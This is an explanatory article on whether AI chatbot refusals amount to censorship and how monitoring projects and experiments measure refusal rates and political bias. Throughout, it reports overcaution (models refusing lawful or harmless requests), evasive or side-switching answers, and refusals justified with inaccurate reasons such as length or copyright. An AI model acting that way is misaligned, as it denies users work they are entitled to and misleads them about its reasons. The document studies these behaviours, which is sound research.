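# Safety Refusals, Censorship Claims and AI Policy

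## What AI refusals are and what counts as censorship

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek run on large language models, which are computer programs that produce text in reply to a request, or prompt. These chatbots answer most requests but refuse some. A refusal is any response in which an AI system declines all or part of a request. The chatbot may reply that it cannot help with the topic, return an error, or do only part of the task.

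AI companies usually explain refusals as a way of preventing harm, and critics often call them censorship. The argument is hard to settle, partly because "refusal" and "censorship" can each mean several things, and partly because people outside the company can rarely see what caused a given refusal.

Many AI refusals are unrelated to the dispute over censorship. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) sorts refusals into 16 categories under two headings. A "cannot" refusal reflects a limit of the model, such as being unable to draw pictures or lacking information about events after its training data end. Complaints about censorship concern "should not" refusals, which reflect a rule, such as one that protects privacy or withholds dangerous information.

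### Where a refusal comes from

Developers can shape what a model refuses at several points. They first select and filter the text it learns from. Then, in fine-tuning, they show it sample prompts with ideal answers, some of which are refusals. Later, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, reviewers rank answers to the same prompt, and the training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. If reviewers regularly rank a refusal above an answer, the model learns to refuse that kind of request, and probably some harmless requests that resemble it.

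After training, the developer or a business that builds a product on the model can add instructions called a system prompt. The model receives them before the user's words, and the user normally does not see them. A bank might use a system prompt to keep its assistant on the subject of banking.

A filter, or classifier, is a separate program from the model that checks the prompt, the answer or both against a list of forbidden kinds of content. The model may produce a good answer that the filter keeps from the user. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) fed Wikipedia pages to the filter that OpenAI offers to developers. It flagged a passage describing the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. Violence accounted for 81.5% of everything the filter flagged, much of it history and news.

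A usage policy is a company's published rules on what its AI system may be used for. It guides the people who write the training examples, system prompts and filter categories, but blocks nothing by itself. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a study by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, notes that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and OpenAI all instruct users not to break local laws.

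The form of a refusal gives some clue to its source. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 models to describe 2,371 political figures in up to six languages and divided the refusals by form:

- An error refusal is an error message in place of any answer.
- A canned refusal is a fixed text that comes back word for word in reply to clearly different prompts.
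- A generated refusal is one that the model composes afresh, so that its wording varies and it may not recur on a second try.

They attribute errors and canned texts to filters, and generated refusals to fine-tuning. The results broadly fit this explanation. Gemini returned far more errors with its default safety filters on than with most of them off, although the two runs also used different versions of Gemini. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT gave canned texts, and every model generated some refusals. Still, the link between a refusal's form and its source is an assumption. A model can learn a canned text in training, and some generated refusals came from models that did not recognise the person, which is a "cannot" in the terms above.

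### Full refusals, partial refusals and evasive answers

Refusals also differ in how much they withhold. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu et al., 2025) distinguishes complete refusals, where the model does none of what the user asked, from partial ones, where it objects and then helps to some extent.

Evasive answers, which neither openly decline a request nor fulfill it, are harder to classify. The Oversight Board encountered several. Some models, when asked for a limerick mocking a head of state, wrote one with no criticism in it, and others gave a balanced survey of opinion when told to answer yes or no. Pattison (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, calls such answers deflection and distinguishes them from "hard refusal".

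Researchers disagree on whether evasion counts as refusal. The Oversight Board counted it, as do the criteria in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), which cover answers that look helpful but withhold the core of what the user wanted. Von Recum and colleagues excluded such answers because they considered them a malfunction, and Dai and colleagues described them but left them out of their refusal rates. The same evasive answer can therefore raise one study's refusal figure but not another's.

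Over-refusal, a separate idea, means refusing a request that carries no serious risk of harm. It need not involve politics. For example, a chatbot over-refuses if it won't explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program. A more contentious case occurred in 2025, when GPT-5 declined to repeat Wikipedia's article on ethnic stereotypes because the article contained stereotypes. Yadav and colleagues treat political censorship as one kind of over-refusal. That seems right, but an over-refusal on a political topic is not necessarily censorship, since a clumsy filter would produce the same refusal.

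### Narrow and wide senses of censorship

In the narrow sense, censorship means state censorship, the suppression of expression by a government, either directly or through pressure on private firms. In the wider sense, any organization with enough power over what people say or read can censor, including a broadcaster or a software company.

The philosopher J.P. Messina defends a version of the wide sense in *Private Censorship*. He starts from cases that almost everybody would accept as censorship, including North Korea's control of the press, the burning of books by German students in 1933, and the American network CBS's decision to cut a musical short about Chinese censorship from one of its own dramas. On his account, each is an attempt to suppress content because the censor thinks it dangerous, a threat to moral, political or religious orthodoxy, or bad for the censor's own material interests.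 A rule that students raise their hands before speaking is therefore not censorship, and neither is an editor's decision to turn down an article for lack of space. Turning it down because it would offend an advertiser is censorship.

In *The Possibility and Defensibility of Nonstate 'Censorship'*, Cohen and Cohen define censorship even more broadly, as one agent intentionally denying another some liberty to communicate. By this definition, a person who successfully shushes a neighbour in the theatre has censored them. Both accounts are meant to be descriptive, so calling something censorship does not by itself mean it is wrong. In *Caveat Censor*, a review of Messina's book, Friedland doubts this neutrality and reads the book's definition as treating censorship as morally dubious from the start. The doubt has some force outside philosophy, where people rarely use the word approvingly. "Private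 content restriction" is a less loaded name for a company's own limit on what its product will say, and it leaves open whether that limit is also censorship.

People who agree on all the facts about an AI refusal can still disagree about whether it is censorship, because they define the word differently. A company that trains its model to withhold bomb-making instructions suppresses content because it is dangerous. On Messina's account, the company is arguably censoring, and arguably right to do so, but on the narrow account it isn't censoring at all.

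A user who is refused a protest flyer can still write one, and a company that declines to write it looks more like a ghostwriter turning down a job than a platform deleting a post. The charge of censorship is stronger when the user wanted information, because Messina's account covers stopping people from reaching content as well as from expressing it.

The larger difficulty is that a refusal may be unintentional. Messina's censor acts for a reason, and Cohen and Cohen expressly rule out accidental censorship, but a refusal may come from an unplanned gap in the training data. Noels and colleagues concede that outsiders often cannot establish the intent behind a language model's behavior, and they use "censorship" without requiring it. A technical paper may therefore report a "censorship rate" where there is no censor in Messina's sense or in Cohen and Cohen's.

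### Why the First Amendment binds governments and not companies

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars Congress from abridging the freedom of speech or of the press. It restricts only the government, a limit known as the state action doctrine. *'Private Censorship' with J.P. Messina*, a podcast episode from the American free-speech group FIRE, states that private institutions are generally free to restrict speech. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites the Supreme Court for the same rule and adds that the amendment also gives companies strong protection. A law dictating how a social media firm moderates its site might limit the firm's right to decide what the site carries. An American whose chatbot declines a political request therefore generally has no First Amendment claim against the company that provides it.

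Jawboning is informal government pressure on a private firm to change what speech it carries or produces. For example, a minister might call an AI company and mention a possible investigation unless its chatbot drops a topic. The minister has passed no law, but the refusals that follow may be the government's doing as much as the company's. If the pressure caused the change, this would be state censorship even in the narrow sense.

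### Restricting a subject and restricting a viewpoint

Messina describes a biology professor who cuts off a student's diatribe about the military-industrial complex. The professor is restricting the subject and may have no interest in suppressing the student's opinion. But Messina counts it as censorship when a teacher keeps controversial opinions out of a discussion to which they are relevant. American law makes a similar distinction. Restricting speech because of the position it takes is called viewpoint discrimination, and courts treat it as almost automatically unconstitutional when a government does it.

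Chatbots can restrict a subject or a viewpoint. In the Oversight Board's March 2026 tests, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Flash were reluctant to give a yes-or-no opinion on political leaders, regardless of country, which is a restriction on subject. A chatbot that would write an essay for gun control but not one against it would be restricting a viewpoint.

Some of the Board's results fall between the two. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a flyer criticising Donald Trump in all five attempts and one criticising Xi Jinping in none, so it treated the leaders unequally. Viewpoint discrimination is a plausible explanation but not a proven one, because the flyer prompts asked only for criticism and didn't test whether the model would write a flyer praising Xi. Subject restrictions can also favour one side. A ban on discussing corruption, for example, applies to everyone but mostly helps the people in office.

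### Harm, viewpoint and law as reasons for refusing

An AI model makes a harm-based refusal because the answer could help cause a specific injury, regardless of the opinion the request expresses. The standard example is declining to give a recipe for nerve gas, whatever the politics of the person asking.

A viewpoint-based refusal depends on which side of a question the request takes, as with the one-sided gun-control essay.

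A law-based refusal follows a legal restriction, whether or not that restriction applies to the user. In a request sent from Australia, the Oversight Board asked Gemini 3 Pro for a flyer critical of the King of Thailand. The model replied that it could not produce content that violated lèse-majesté laws, which make insulting a monarch a crime.

These reasons can overlap. A lèse-majesté law forbids criticism of the king and permits praise, so a model that follows it takes on the law's bias. A model may also defer to such a law without the company intending it. Pattison asked 18 model configurations for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. The models routinely declined, even though their answers engaged with the reason for doubting the rule in 57.5% of cases. A model with that habit might also protect a dictator's speech laws.

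### Why the stated reason is weak evidence

When Noels and colleagues asked DeepSeek about Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, it apologised and described itself as an assistant made to be "helpful and harmless". That wording suggests the refusal was meant to prevent harm. Compliance with the law is at least as likely an explanation, because Chinese regulations require generative AI to uphold "Core Socialist Values", and so is the company's own wish to avoid one side of a sensitive question. The reply would read the same in each case. Llama 4 Maverick often gave the Oversight Board even less explanation, saying only that it could not help.

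Longer explanations are not much more reliable. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to make a flyer against Turkey's president on the ground that it made no such material about any political figure, "regardless of country", but it did so for Trump and King Charles III. In the Dai study, 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals to repeat Wikipedia text cited length. One of the pages was "Persecution of Uyghurs in China", which was longer than nearly all the others, but in more than 380 instances the model repeated longer articles. Some refusals cited copyright, although Wikipedia's licence allows copying.

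A model generates its explanation of a refusal the same way it generates any other text. It has no record of its own training to consult, but it has learned what refusals usually sound like. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of 3,200 pairs of queries and responses, found that most models justified their refusals on ethical grounds, which shifts the blame onto the user. These justifications show how models word their refusals but are little evidence of what caused them.

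Filters can be just as uninformative. *Silenced by Design* (El Touny, 2026) describes how Microsoft's Copilot declined to summarise an article about Lavender, an AI system linked to Israel's war in Gaza, and cited only "blocked content". ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all summarised it. El Touny could explain the refusal in three ways: as a developer's block on a geopolitical topic, a precaution against dangerous information, or a filter for graphic material. The other chatbots' summaries show that the refusal was avoidable, but not which explanation is correct.

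### Suppression without a refusal

A model can also keep a view from its users while appearing to answer. In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed policy statement about this possibility. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the agency was concerned that companies train models to insert "ideologically motivated distortions" into answers to factual questions.

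In February 2025, Dai and colleagues asked DeepSeek to repeat text from Wikipedia's page on Taiwan, and it refused. By April it responded with a different text, which called Taiwan an "inalienable part of China". Counting only open refusals would make this change look like an improvement. Dai and colleagues also found GPT-5 offering summaries or redacted versions instead of the requested text, and they call such strategies deceptive. That description seems fair when a model agrees to repeat a text and then stops partway, but too harsh when it says openly that it will leave out the graphic parts.

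Omissions are harder to detect than refusals, because someone has to decide what a complete answer would contain. Noels and colleagues based that standard on the models' own answers. If at least 80% of the models mentioned, for example, that a politician had committed a certain crime, they counted leaving it out as "soft censorship". By this measure Wenxiaoyan, from the Chinese company Baidu, seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but often left things out about them. The evidence is thin, though. Most of the models were Western, so a non-Western model could score badly just for differing from them, and models that wrote shorter answers tended to omit more. On crimes, the models reached the 80% mark for only nine of the 57 figures born in China.

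## How monitoring projects turn refusals into free-speech scores

Several groups outside the AI companies count refusals and publish the results as scores or rankings. They choose prompts, send them to various models, decide which responses count as refusals, and combine those decisions into a score. A choice at any of these steps can raise or lower a company's ranking, and projects that seem to measure the same thing have produced conflicting rankings.

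SpeechMap is an open-source, volunteer-run project that tests whether models will write contentious speech on request. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University that advocates for freedom of expression, tested chatbots in February 2024 and again in 2025. Dai and colleagues built a monitoring system called AI Watchman for their study of Wikipedia text.

### Choosing the prompts

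SpeechMap's prompts mostly ask for persuasive writing. According to dev.ua's *Developer creates test to "assess freedom of speech" in AI chatbots*, they cover politics, historical narratives, national symbols, political criticism, civil rights and protest. PITTI's *Speechmap collection* republishes the project's data and lists about 2,400 questions. Some go well beyond ordinary politics, and SpeechMap describes the answers to its most-refused questions as probably the most broadly offensive in its data.

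The Future of Free Speech began with a narrower target, "soft" hate speech, meaning speech that is controversial and may hurt members of a community but is not intended to harm them. In its 2024 report, which the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy excerpted, most of the chatbots refused more than 40% of the prompts asking for such speech. The project says on Big Think that all of this speech was legal under the First Amendment and that none of it counted as hate speech even under stricter European standards.

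For *That Violates My Policies*, Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) sent the same 64 prompts to eight models, for 512 in all. Twenty-four of the prompts asked what arguments supporters of a position would make, and the other 40 asked for a Facebook post promoting a position. The subjects included transgender athletes in women's tournaments, blame for the war in Ukraine, the status of Taiwan, and whether COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory. The team left out anything illegal or likely to create legal liability, so it considered all the refused speech lawful. Lawful speech can still be false or cruel, so a refusal in this test is not necessarily a mistake.

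AI Watchman tests access to information by asking models to repeat Wikipedia pages, not to argue for a position. Dai and colleagues took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, and added 20 that earlier research had found to be heavily censored on the Chinese web. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on these 421 topics, then gave each model the words "repeat after me" followed by the text of a page. They chose Wikipedia because its neutral style gives a model few reasons to refuse apart from the subject itself. They also kept each page at one fixed version so that edits could not cause later changes in the refusal rate. A model could repeat every page and still refuse to write political essays.

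In all three projects, the results depend partly on which questions the researchers chose to ask. In *Measuring Free Expression in Generative AI Tools*, a companion chapter to the Future of Free Speech report, Greene and Shapiro (2025) tried to reduce this influence by basing their questions on the news. They drew 50 headlines at random from 30 popular US news sources and had AI models turn them into 264 opinion questions. They then asked GPT-4o, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 to answer each question both ways and write a social media post for each side.

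None of the four refused any requests. The Future of Free Speech tested the same version of Gemini and counted 9% of its responses as refusals. The gap must therefore come largely from differences in the questions and in what each team counted as a refusal.

Some published tests do not count refusals. NewsBusters, a site of the conservative Media Research Center, tested chatbots' opinions instead, faulting them for leaving the United States off a top-ten list for free speech.

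### Judging the responses

The Future of Free Speech team reviewed each response and classified it as accepted or refused. An answer that contradicted the request counted as a refusal, but one that did what the user asked and then added counterarguments counted as accepted. With only two categories, the reviewers had to classify every evasive answer as one or the other.

AI Watchman searches for error messages and fixed phrases such as "I can't repeat". Dai and colleagues compiled the phrases by reading each model's first batch of responses. The method costs little to run and anyone can check it, but it depends on models refusing in the same words over time. When GPT-5 came out, the researchers had to write an almost entirely new list.

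The phrase lists also miss evasive answers, which Dai and colleagues found increasingly common in newer models like GPT-5. OpenAI's refusal rate fell from 3.9% with GPT-4.1 to 1.2% with GPT-5, but part of that drop may come from GPT-5 evading questions that GPT-4.1 would have openly refused.

SpeechMap uses a judge model, an AI model that classifies other models' responses, to label each response complete, evasive or denied. The judge was OpenAI's GPT-4o until 2026, when SpeechMap switched to xAI's Grok-4.1-fast, mainly to save money. The switch cut the average cost of grading a model from $9.91 to $0.66.

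Before switching judges, the project tested how often candidate judges agreed with GPT-4o. It used 100 responses from each scoring category, plus 100 complete answers to the questions that models refuse most. Most candidates gave the same label as GPT-4o on just under 80% of the responses.

The disagreement had little effect on the total scores. SpeechMap had the new judge regrade all 569,000 responses it had collected from 269 models, and about 5% of the labels changed. The share of complete answers went from 63.76% to 63.62%, and the share of denials hardly moved either. Disagreement was probably higher in the trial because the sample drew equally on each category, so it held far more evasive answers than the full data, where they make up about 7%.

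Most disagreements between the judges involved evasive answers. The new judge moved 11,095 responses from complete to evasive and 9,637 from evasive to complete, so the changes nearly cancelled out. Only 849 responses, about 0.15% of the total, moved between complete and denied. The judges almost always agree about plain refusals and plain successes but differ over responses in between, including ones where a model first refuses and then writes what the user wanted.

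The changes did not cancel out for some models. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini rose from 53.7% complete responses to 64.3%, and Google's Gemma-3-27b fell from 82.5% to 74.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 34.9% to 29.0%, and several other Claude models dropped by similar amounts. Anthropic's overall index fell from 42.9 to 39.3, the largest move of any company, and its rank slipped from 19th to 20th. Claude's scores fell because the same responses had received different labels, not because the models had changed.

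SpeechMap suggests that the new judge is more likely to accept a messy answer from a small or old model as complete. SpeechMap has no equally simple explanation for the models that lost points, although the largest group of them scored poorly under both judges. Claude may give more of the borderline answers on which judges disagree.

A judge made by one of the companies on the leaderboard could favour that company, though the old judge had the same problem. There is no sign that Grok's scoring favoured its maker, xAI. xAI's index moved by no more than a point, and it lost first place to the French company Mistral AI in the same update.

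Agreement between judges is also limited evidence of accuracy, because several judges can share a mistake. SpeechMap reviewed 60 responses on which the other models broadly disagreed with GPT-4o, and revised its reference labels where it thought GPT-4o had been wrong. Every candidate then scored better, as the project expected, because the revision had moved the labels towards the consensus. Labels from people are a better check. PITTI has collected some, alongside 2.07 million assessments of SpeechMap responses by GPT-4o and five other AI models.

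Greene and Shapiro instead used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer took the side the user had requested. When they asked for a social media post arguing "no" to a question, GPT-4o and DeepSeek argued "yes" 22% of the time, but a project that counted only open refusals would have recorded a perfect result. When asked to oppose $1.1 billion in funding for public broadcasting, for example, DeepSeek wrote that public broadcasting was a lifeline.

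The judge agreed with human coders 89% of the time, so smaller differences in these figures may be errors. A rate of 22% is harder to attribute to error, particularly since the same judge found that Gemini switched sides in only 2% to 3% of posts. But some switches are weak evidence that a model suppresses political views, such as a failure to argue "no" on the question of whether event organisers should always prioritise attendees' safety.

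### From labels to scores

SpeechMap's headline score for a model is the percentage of its responses that the judge calls complete. Evasive answers and denials both lower it. To compare companies, the project then computes the SpeechMap Index, a six-month exponential moving average. It groups each company's new models by month and gives recent months more weight than earlier ones:

new index = w × average score of this month's models + (1 − w) × old index

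SpeechMap's announcement does not include a value for the weight, w. A common convention sets the weight for a six-month average at 2/7, or about 29%. With that weight, a company's index would fall from 90 to about 81 if it released models averaging 60, and the company would need several months of better releases to recover.

The index therefore reflects which models a company releases, as well as how it treats speech. Grok 4.20 completed 98.2% of requests in its reasoning mode, where the model works through a problem before answering, and 62.6% with reasoning off. The lower figure pulled down xAI's average and put Mistral in first place. According to SpeechMap, the gap may be a side effect of training, because developers may adjust a model's behavior in one mode but not the other.

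The Future of Free Speech published the share of prompts that each model accepted. The refusal rates below are calculated from those shares. It also published a ranking of "free-speech culture", which covers each company's policies and conduct as well as its model's answers.

| Model | Refused, arguments | Refused, Facebook posts | Refused, all prompts | "Free-speech culture" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
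| Grok 4 (xAI) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 65.2% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 0% | 32% | 20% | 60.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 0% | 42% | 27% | 58.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 0% | 15% | 9% | 58.4% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 0% | 7% | 5% | 57.9% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 (Mistral AI) | 0% | 7% | 5% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (DeepSeek) | 21% | 20% | 20% | 31.5% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba) | 25% | 60% | 47% | 21.9% |

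Six of the eight models explained every position they were asked about, and if they refused anything, it was a request for a post to publish. The two Chinese models also refused some requests for arguments, all on subjects that are sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre or the treatment of the Uyghurs.

The culture score comes from a 27-item questionnaire worth up to 66 points. The think tank's staff filled it in and then sent it to the companies for comment. The prompt test accounts for only 16 of the points. Another 16 are for terms of service and usage policies, and 10 are for supporting AI literacy and many languages. The remaining points are for public commitments to free speech, disclosure about training, transparency towards users, and open release of the model.

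AI Watchman's website charts the percentage of pages each model refuses in each category over time, rather than ranking the models. In September 2025 the average refusal rates were 1.2% for GPT-5, 2.4% for OpenAI's moderation filter, 2.5% for DeepSeek in English, 2.7% for DeepSeek in Chinese and 3.9% for GPT-4.1. By that measure DeepSeek looks more open than GPT-4.1, but on the Chinese sensitive topics it refused 30.9% of pages, compared with 4.9% for GPT-4.1. Those topics are only 20 of the 421, so they have little effect on the average.

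### Following changes over time

Chatbots appear to have become less restrictive between the Future of Free Speech's 2024 and 2025 tests. Anthropic's refusal rate fell from 64% to 27%, Google's from 54% to 9% and OpenAI's from 29% to 20%. Anthropic's model refused every request for a Facebook post in 2024 and 42% of such requests in 2025. The team added prompts between the tests, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the new prompts are unlikely to explain all of the large drops for Anthropic and Google.

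AI Watchman queries the models it monitors every two weeks, so it can date changes more precisely than two tests 18 months apart. It detected changes that OpenAI had not announced. Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. GPT-5's refusal rate for abortion pages rose from 0% to 20% in the week of September 2, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% a week later.

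These percentages are based on very few pages. The jump to 20% on abortion came from two of them, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". Since a model may answer the same prompt differently on different days, Dai and colleagues ran some prompts another 100 times on GPT-4.1. The model refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused an unrelated page, "Skilled worker". It openly refused the page "Abortion" 88 times and avoided repeating it in the other 12 runs.

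The reruns make it likely that the model had become stricter about abortion. GPT-4.1 had not refused the page "Anti-abortion movements" in the regular monitoring, but it did so in 75 of the 100 new runs. Monitoring that tests each page once every two weeks can easily miss such a refusal or record chance variation as a change. Dai and colleagues reran the abortion pages but not the Israel ones, so the Israel finding is less secure.

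The cause remains unknown in both cases. Texas legislators passed a bill allowing lawsuits against distributors of abortion medication on September 3, and Gaza received heavy news coverage in late August. Dai and colleagues mention both as possible explanations but say they can only speculate. The increase in refusals about Israel appeared in GPT-4.1 but not in GPT-5 or the moderation filter, which would be odd if OpenAI had adopted a new company-wide policy.

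### Why the rankings conflict

Mistral leads SpeechMap's latest leaderboard but comes sixth of eight in the Future of Free Speech's culture ranking, where OpenAI is second and Anthropic third. SpeechMap puts those two near the bottom. Its first leaderboard ranked OpenAI 16th and Anthropic 18th of 19.

Most of this conflict disappears when the comparison covers only the models' answers. Mistral Medium 3.1 earned 15.2 of the 16 points in the prompt test, against 12.8 for GPT-5 and 11.7 for Claude Sonnet 4. On those points alone, Mistral would tie with Meta for second place, OpenAI would tie with DeepSeek for fifth, and Anthropic would come seventh. Mistral fell behind because it earned no points for free-speech commitments or for disclosure about training, where OpenAI earned 10 and Anthropic 7.

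Mistral Medium 3.1 also scored zero for openness because it is not an open model, although SpeechMap singles Mistral out for its record of open releases. Those releases include Mistral 3 Large, the first model from outside xAI to take the top score on SpeechMap.

Including the other points is defensible because a company can change a permissive model overnight, and Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues want companies to have public rules that would make such a change harder. But the resulting score measures how a company governs speech, which is a poor guide to what its chatbot will write.

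The think tank's publicity blurred this distinction. The Future of Free Speech's *AI Laws and Chatbots Face a Global Free Speech Test* (2025), the press release for the report, lists the models in the order of the culture ranking but presents this as their order of openness to contested issues. It also describes DeepSeek as one of the two most restrictive models and as frequently refusing politically sensitive topics, although DeepSeek refused as many prompts as GPT-5 and fewer than Claude. The release mentions only in its next finding that xAI, Meta and Mistral were the most willing to engage.

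Even when only answers are counted, the two projects' scores differ widely. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 73% of the Future of Free Speech's prompts, while the later Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 29% on SpeechMap with the new judge. The projects tested different models, but they also set different tasks. More than a third of the think tank's prompts only asked what one side argues, and Claude Sonnet 4 answered all of them. It accepted 58% of the prompts for Facebook posts, which are closer to SpeechMap's requests. SpeechMap also includes more extreme requests and gives no credit for evasive answers.

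Small gaps in either ranking mean little. The prompt test has 64 prompts, so each response counts for about 1.6 percentage points, and GPT-5's lead over Claude is four responses. In the culture ranking, half a point out of 66 separates third, fourth and fifth place. On SpeechMap, changing the judge made Anthropic and Alibaba swap places.

### The projects' caveats and their case for measuring

The researchers are fairly open about their projects' weaknesses. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues chose their prompts by consensus rather than by sampling, used only English, sent each prompt once and looked only at the first reply. They accessed the models through developer interfaces, which may behave differently from the public chatbots, but a manual check with 12 prompts per model found no significant difference. Greene and Shapiro relied on English-language sources focused on the United States.

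SpeechMap's founder, who goes by the name xlr8harder, told AIM Research in *Grok Snaps ChatGPT Hides and One Hacker Logged It All* that the judge models could be biased and that technical noise could affect the results. The project also acknowledges neglecting some topics. It says its purpose is to follow trends, both to help users choose a model and to keep companies from unintentionally becoming more restrictive, and it does not treat a score of 100% as the goal. But its leaderboard puts the highest score at the top, which encourages readers to treat higher scores as better.

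Money limits what all of these projects can do. SpeechMap depends on donations. Dai and colleagues estimate that weekly monitoring of two OpenAI models and DeepSeek would cost between $11,180 and $14,300 a year. Repeating the queries to measure random variation would make the scores more reliable, but they estimate that it could multiply that cost by a hundred.

Monitoring projects still test models' responses partly because companies disclose little about training. None of the eight companies in the Future of Free Speech's report discloses its training data in useful detail, and outsiders know little about how companies instruct the people who rate answers during training. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues argue that a model's responses, together with the company's published policies, are therefore a valuable indicator of how the model treats speech. SpeechMap adds that people increasingly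 write, search and argue through these models, so a model's limits can become limits on what its users say.

Dai and colleagues present their charts more modestly, as a starting point for journalists and other researchers. That seems the safest use of such data. A sudden rise in refusals about abortion is worth investigating even if nobody yet knows the cause. Measurement can also prompt a correction, as when xAI changed the instructions for one of its models after a low SpeechMap score.

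### Two models with the same score

A single percentage cannot show whether a model favours a political side. Suppose a project asks each of two models for 200 essays. Of these, 100 are ordinary political essays, 50 supporting each of two parties, and the other 100 call for some group to lose its rights.

Model A completes 95 of the ordinary essays and 25 of the essays against a group's rights. Model B completes 60 of each. Each model completes 120 of the 200 essays, so both score 60%.

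But B completed 60 ordinary essays, all 50 for one party and only 10 of the 50 for the other. That is strong evidence of favouritism, because chance would almost never produce such a gap. A's ordinary essays cannot have a similar gap, because it failed to complete only five. Even if all five were for the same party, the split would be 50 to 45. A's score is low because it refuses most essays of the other kind.

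A is still open to criticism. Its 25 completed essays might all target the same group, and anyone who believes a chatbot should write whatever is lawful will object to the 75 refusals. Those refusals also may not be based on harm. An essay against a group's rights doesn't explain how to cause a specific injury, and A might be willing to write one defending those rights. The project could find out by requesting both kinds of essay. So far, only B has been shown to favour a side, but a leaderboard would rank the two models equally.

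The Future of Free Speech looked for one-sidedness in 2024. According to the passage in The Volokh Conspiracy, the chatbots were generally willing to support only one side of certain arguments, though the report called its evidence anecdotal. Many of the 2025 prompts also come in opposing versions, for example that Taiwan is a sovereign state and that it is not, but the main results combine the two sides.

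## Experiments that try to separate harm avoidance from viewpoint suppression

To distinguish between possible reasons for refusals, researchers change one political detail of a request, such as the country it concerns or the side it takes, while keeping the task the same, and check whether the model refuses more often.

### The logic of paired prompts

Suppose a model writes a protest flyer against the British government but declines to write one against the Saudi government. The two requests are paired prompts, identical except for the country. Something about the country must have affected the response, because a general reluctance to write political material would have affected both flyers.

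Answers also vary by chance, so researchers repeat prompts or use many prompt pairs, and the more careful studies measure how much responses vary for non-political reasons. For *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) wrote 61 imaginary scenarios in which one country commits a war crime or another breach of international law against another country. They then swapped the countries and had a judge model score, from 0 to 15, how differently each of seven models treated the two versions.

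Much of the raw difference between two answers has nothing to do with politics. Rewording a prompt's opening sentence alone produced a substantial difference. Swapping the countries added 1.24 points to that when the two were in conflict or tension, as Russia and Ukraine are, and 0.57 points when they were fictional or had no recent conflict.

A paired test must also count refusals, which many bias audits discard before scoring. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, asked three small models about people with mental health conditions, described as either American or North Korean. In one set, Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 questions about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. The researchers then ran the refusals through seven bias-scoring tools. None identified the gap, because each tool scores one response at a time and a polite refusal contains nothing offensive.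 Including the refusals made several tools report less bias against North Koreans, even though Llama had refused more questions about them.

Refusals are also easy to miscount. In a second set of questions, Kashif and colleagues found that Llama refused North Korean prompts 1.76 times as often as American ones. If they had searched only for "can't" with a straight apostrophe, they would have missed 20 refusals with a curly one, and the ratio would have been 1.15.

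The method's main weakness is that changing a name can change more than the politics of a request. Distributing a flyer against the Saudi government is more dangerous than distributing one against the British government, so a model trained to protect users might refuse the first without favouring either government. A name can also make a scenario less believable. Two of the Qwen models that Abboud and colleagues tested rejected the premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% and 14.2% of the conflict and tension pairs. Asking the models to accept the premise made both more even-handed. A good paired test can therefore show that a model treats two requests unequally, but finding out why usually takes further evidence.

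### The Oversight Board's test of political criticism

In March 2026 the Oversight Board tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI on requests about ten places. Five of them (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US) have no such laws or rarely enforce them. Freedom House, an American organization that rates political freedom, classes the first five as "not free" and the others as "free".

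In each place the Board chose four targets: a high office, a named person, a governing institution and the government as a whole. It then made seven requests about each target:

- Two asked for criticism, in the form of a protest flyer and a satirical limerick.
- Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion on whether the target had done a good job, whether there were good reasons to join a protest against it, and whether the user should support it.
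- Two involved violence, asking for an argument that violence against the target was justified and for a limerick depicting or endorsing it.

The Board sent every request to every model five times, for a total of 14,000 queries, of which 13,524 returned a response. It sent all the queries from an internet address in Australia, where it is legal to criticise any of these governments. The Board turned off the optional safety filters of the cloud services it used, so the refusals probably came from the models themselves. It also told the models to follow the user's instructions exactly, which may have made them refuse less than usual.

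Human reviewers labelled 1,090 responses, and the Board used those labels to build classifiers that labelled the rest. On a separate sample of 390 responses, the classifiers matched the reviewers 97% of the time, so labelling errors are unlikely to account for the main result.

| Request | Refused, restrictive places | Refused, permissive places |
|---|---|---|
| Political criticism | 34% | 14% |
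| Yes-or-no opinion | 41% | 41% |
| Material involving violence | 92% | 94% |

Only the difference for political criticism was statistically significant. After adjusting for the model, place and target, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal (refusals divided by other responses) were 8.6 times as high for restrictive places. The confidence interval runs from 2.75 to 27.1, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. The raw percentages give a ratio of only about 3.2, probably because they pool models that refuse often with models that never do.

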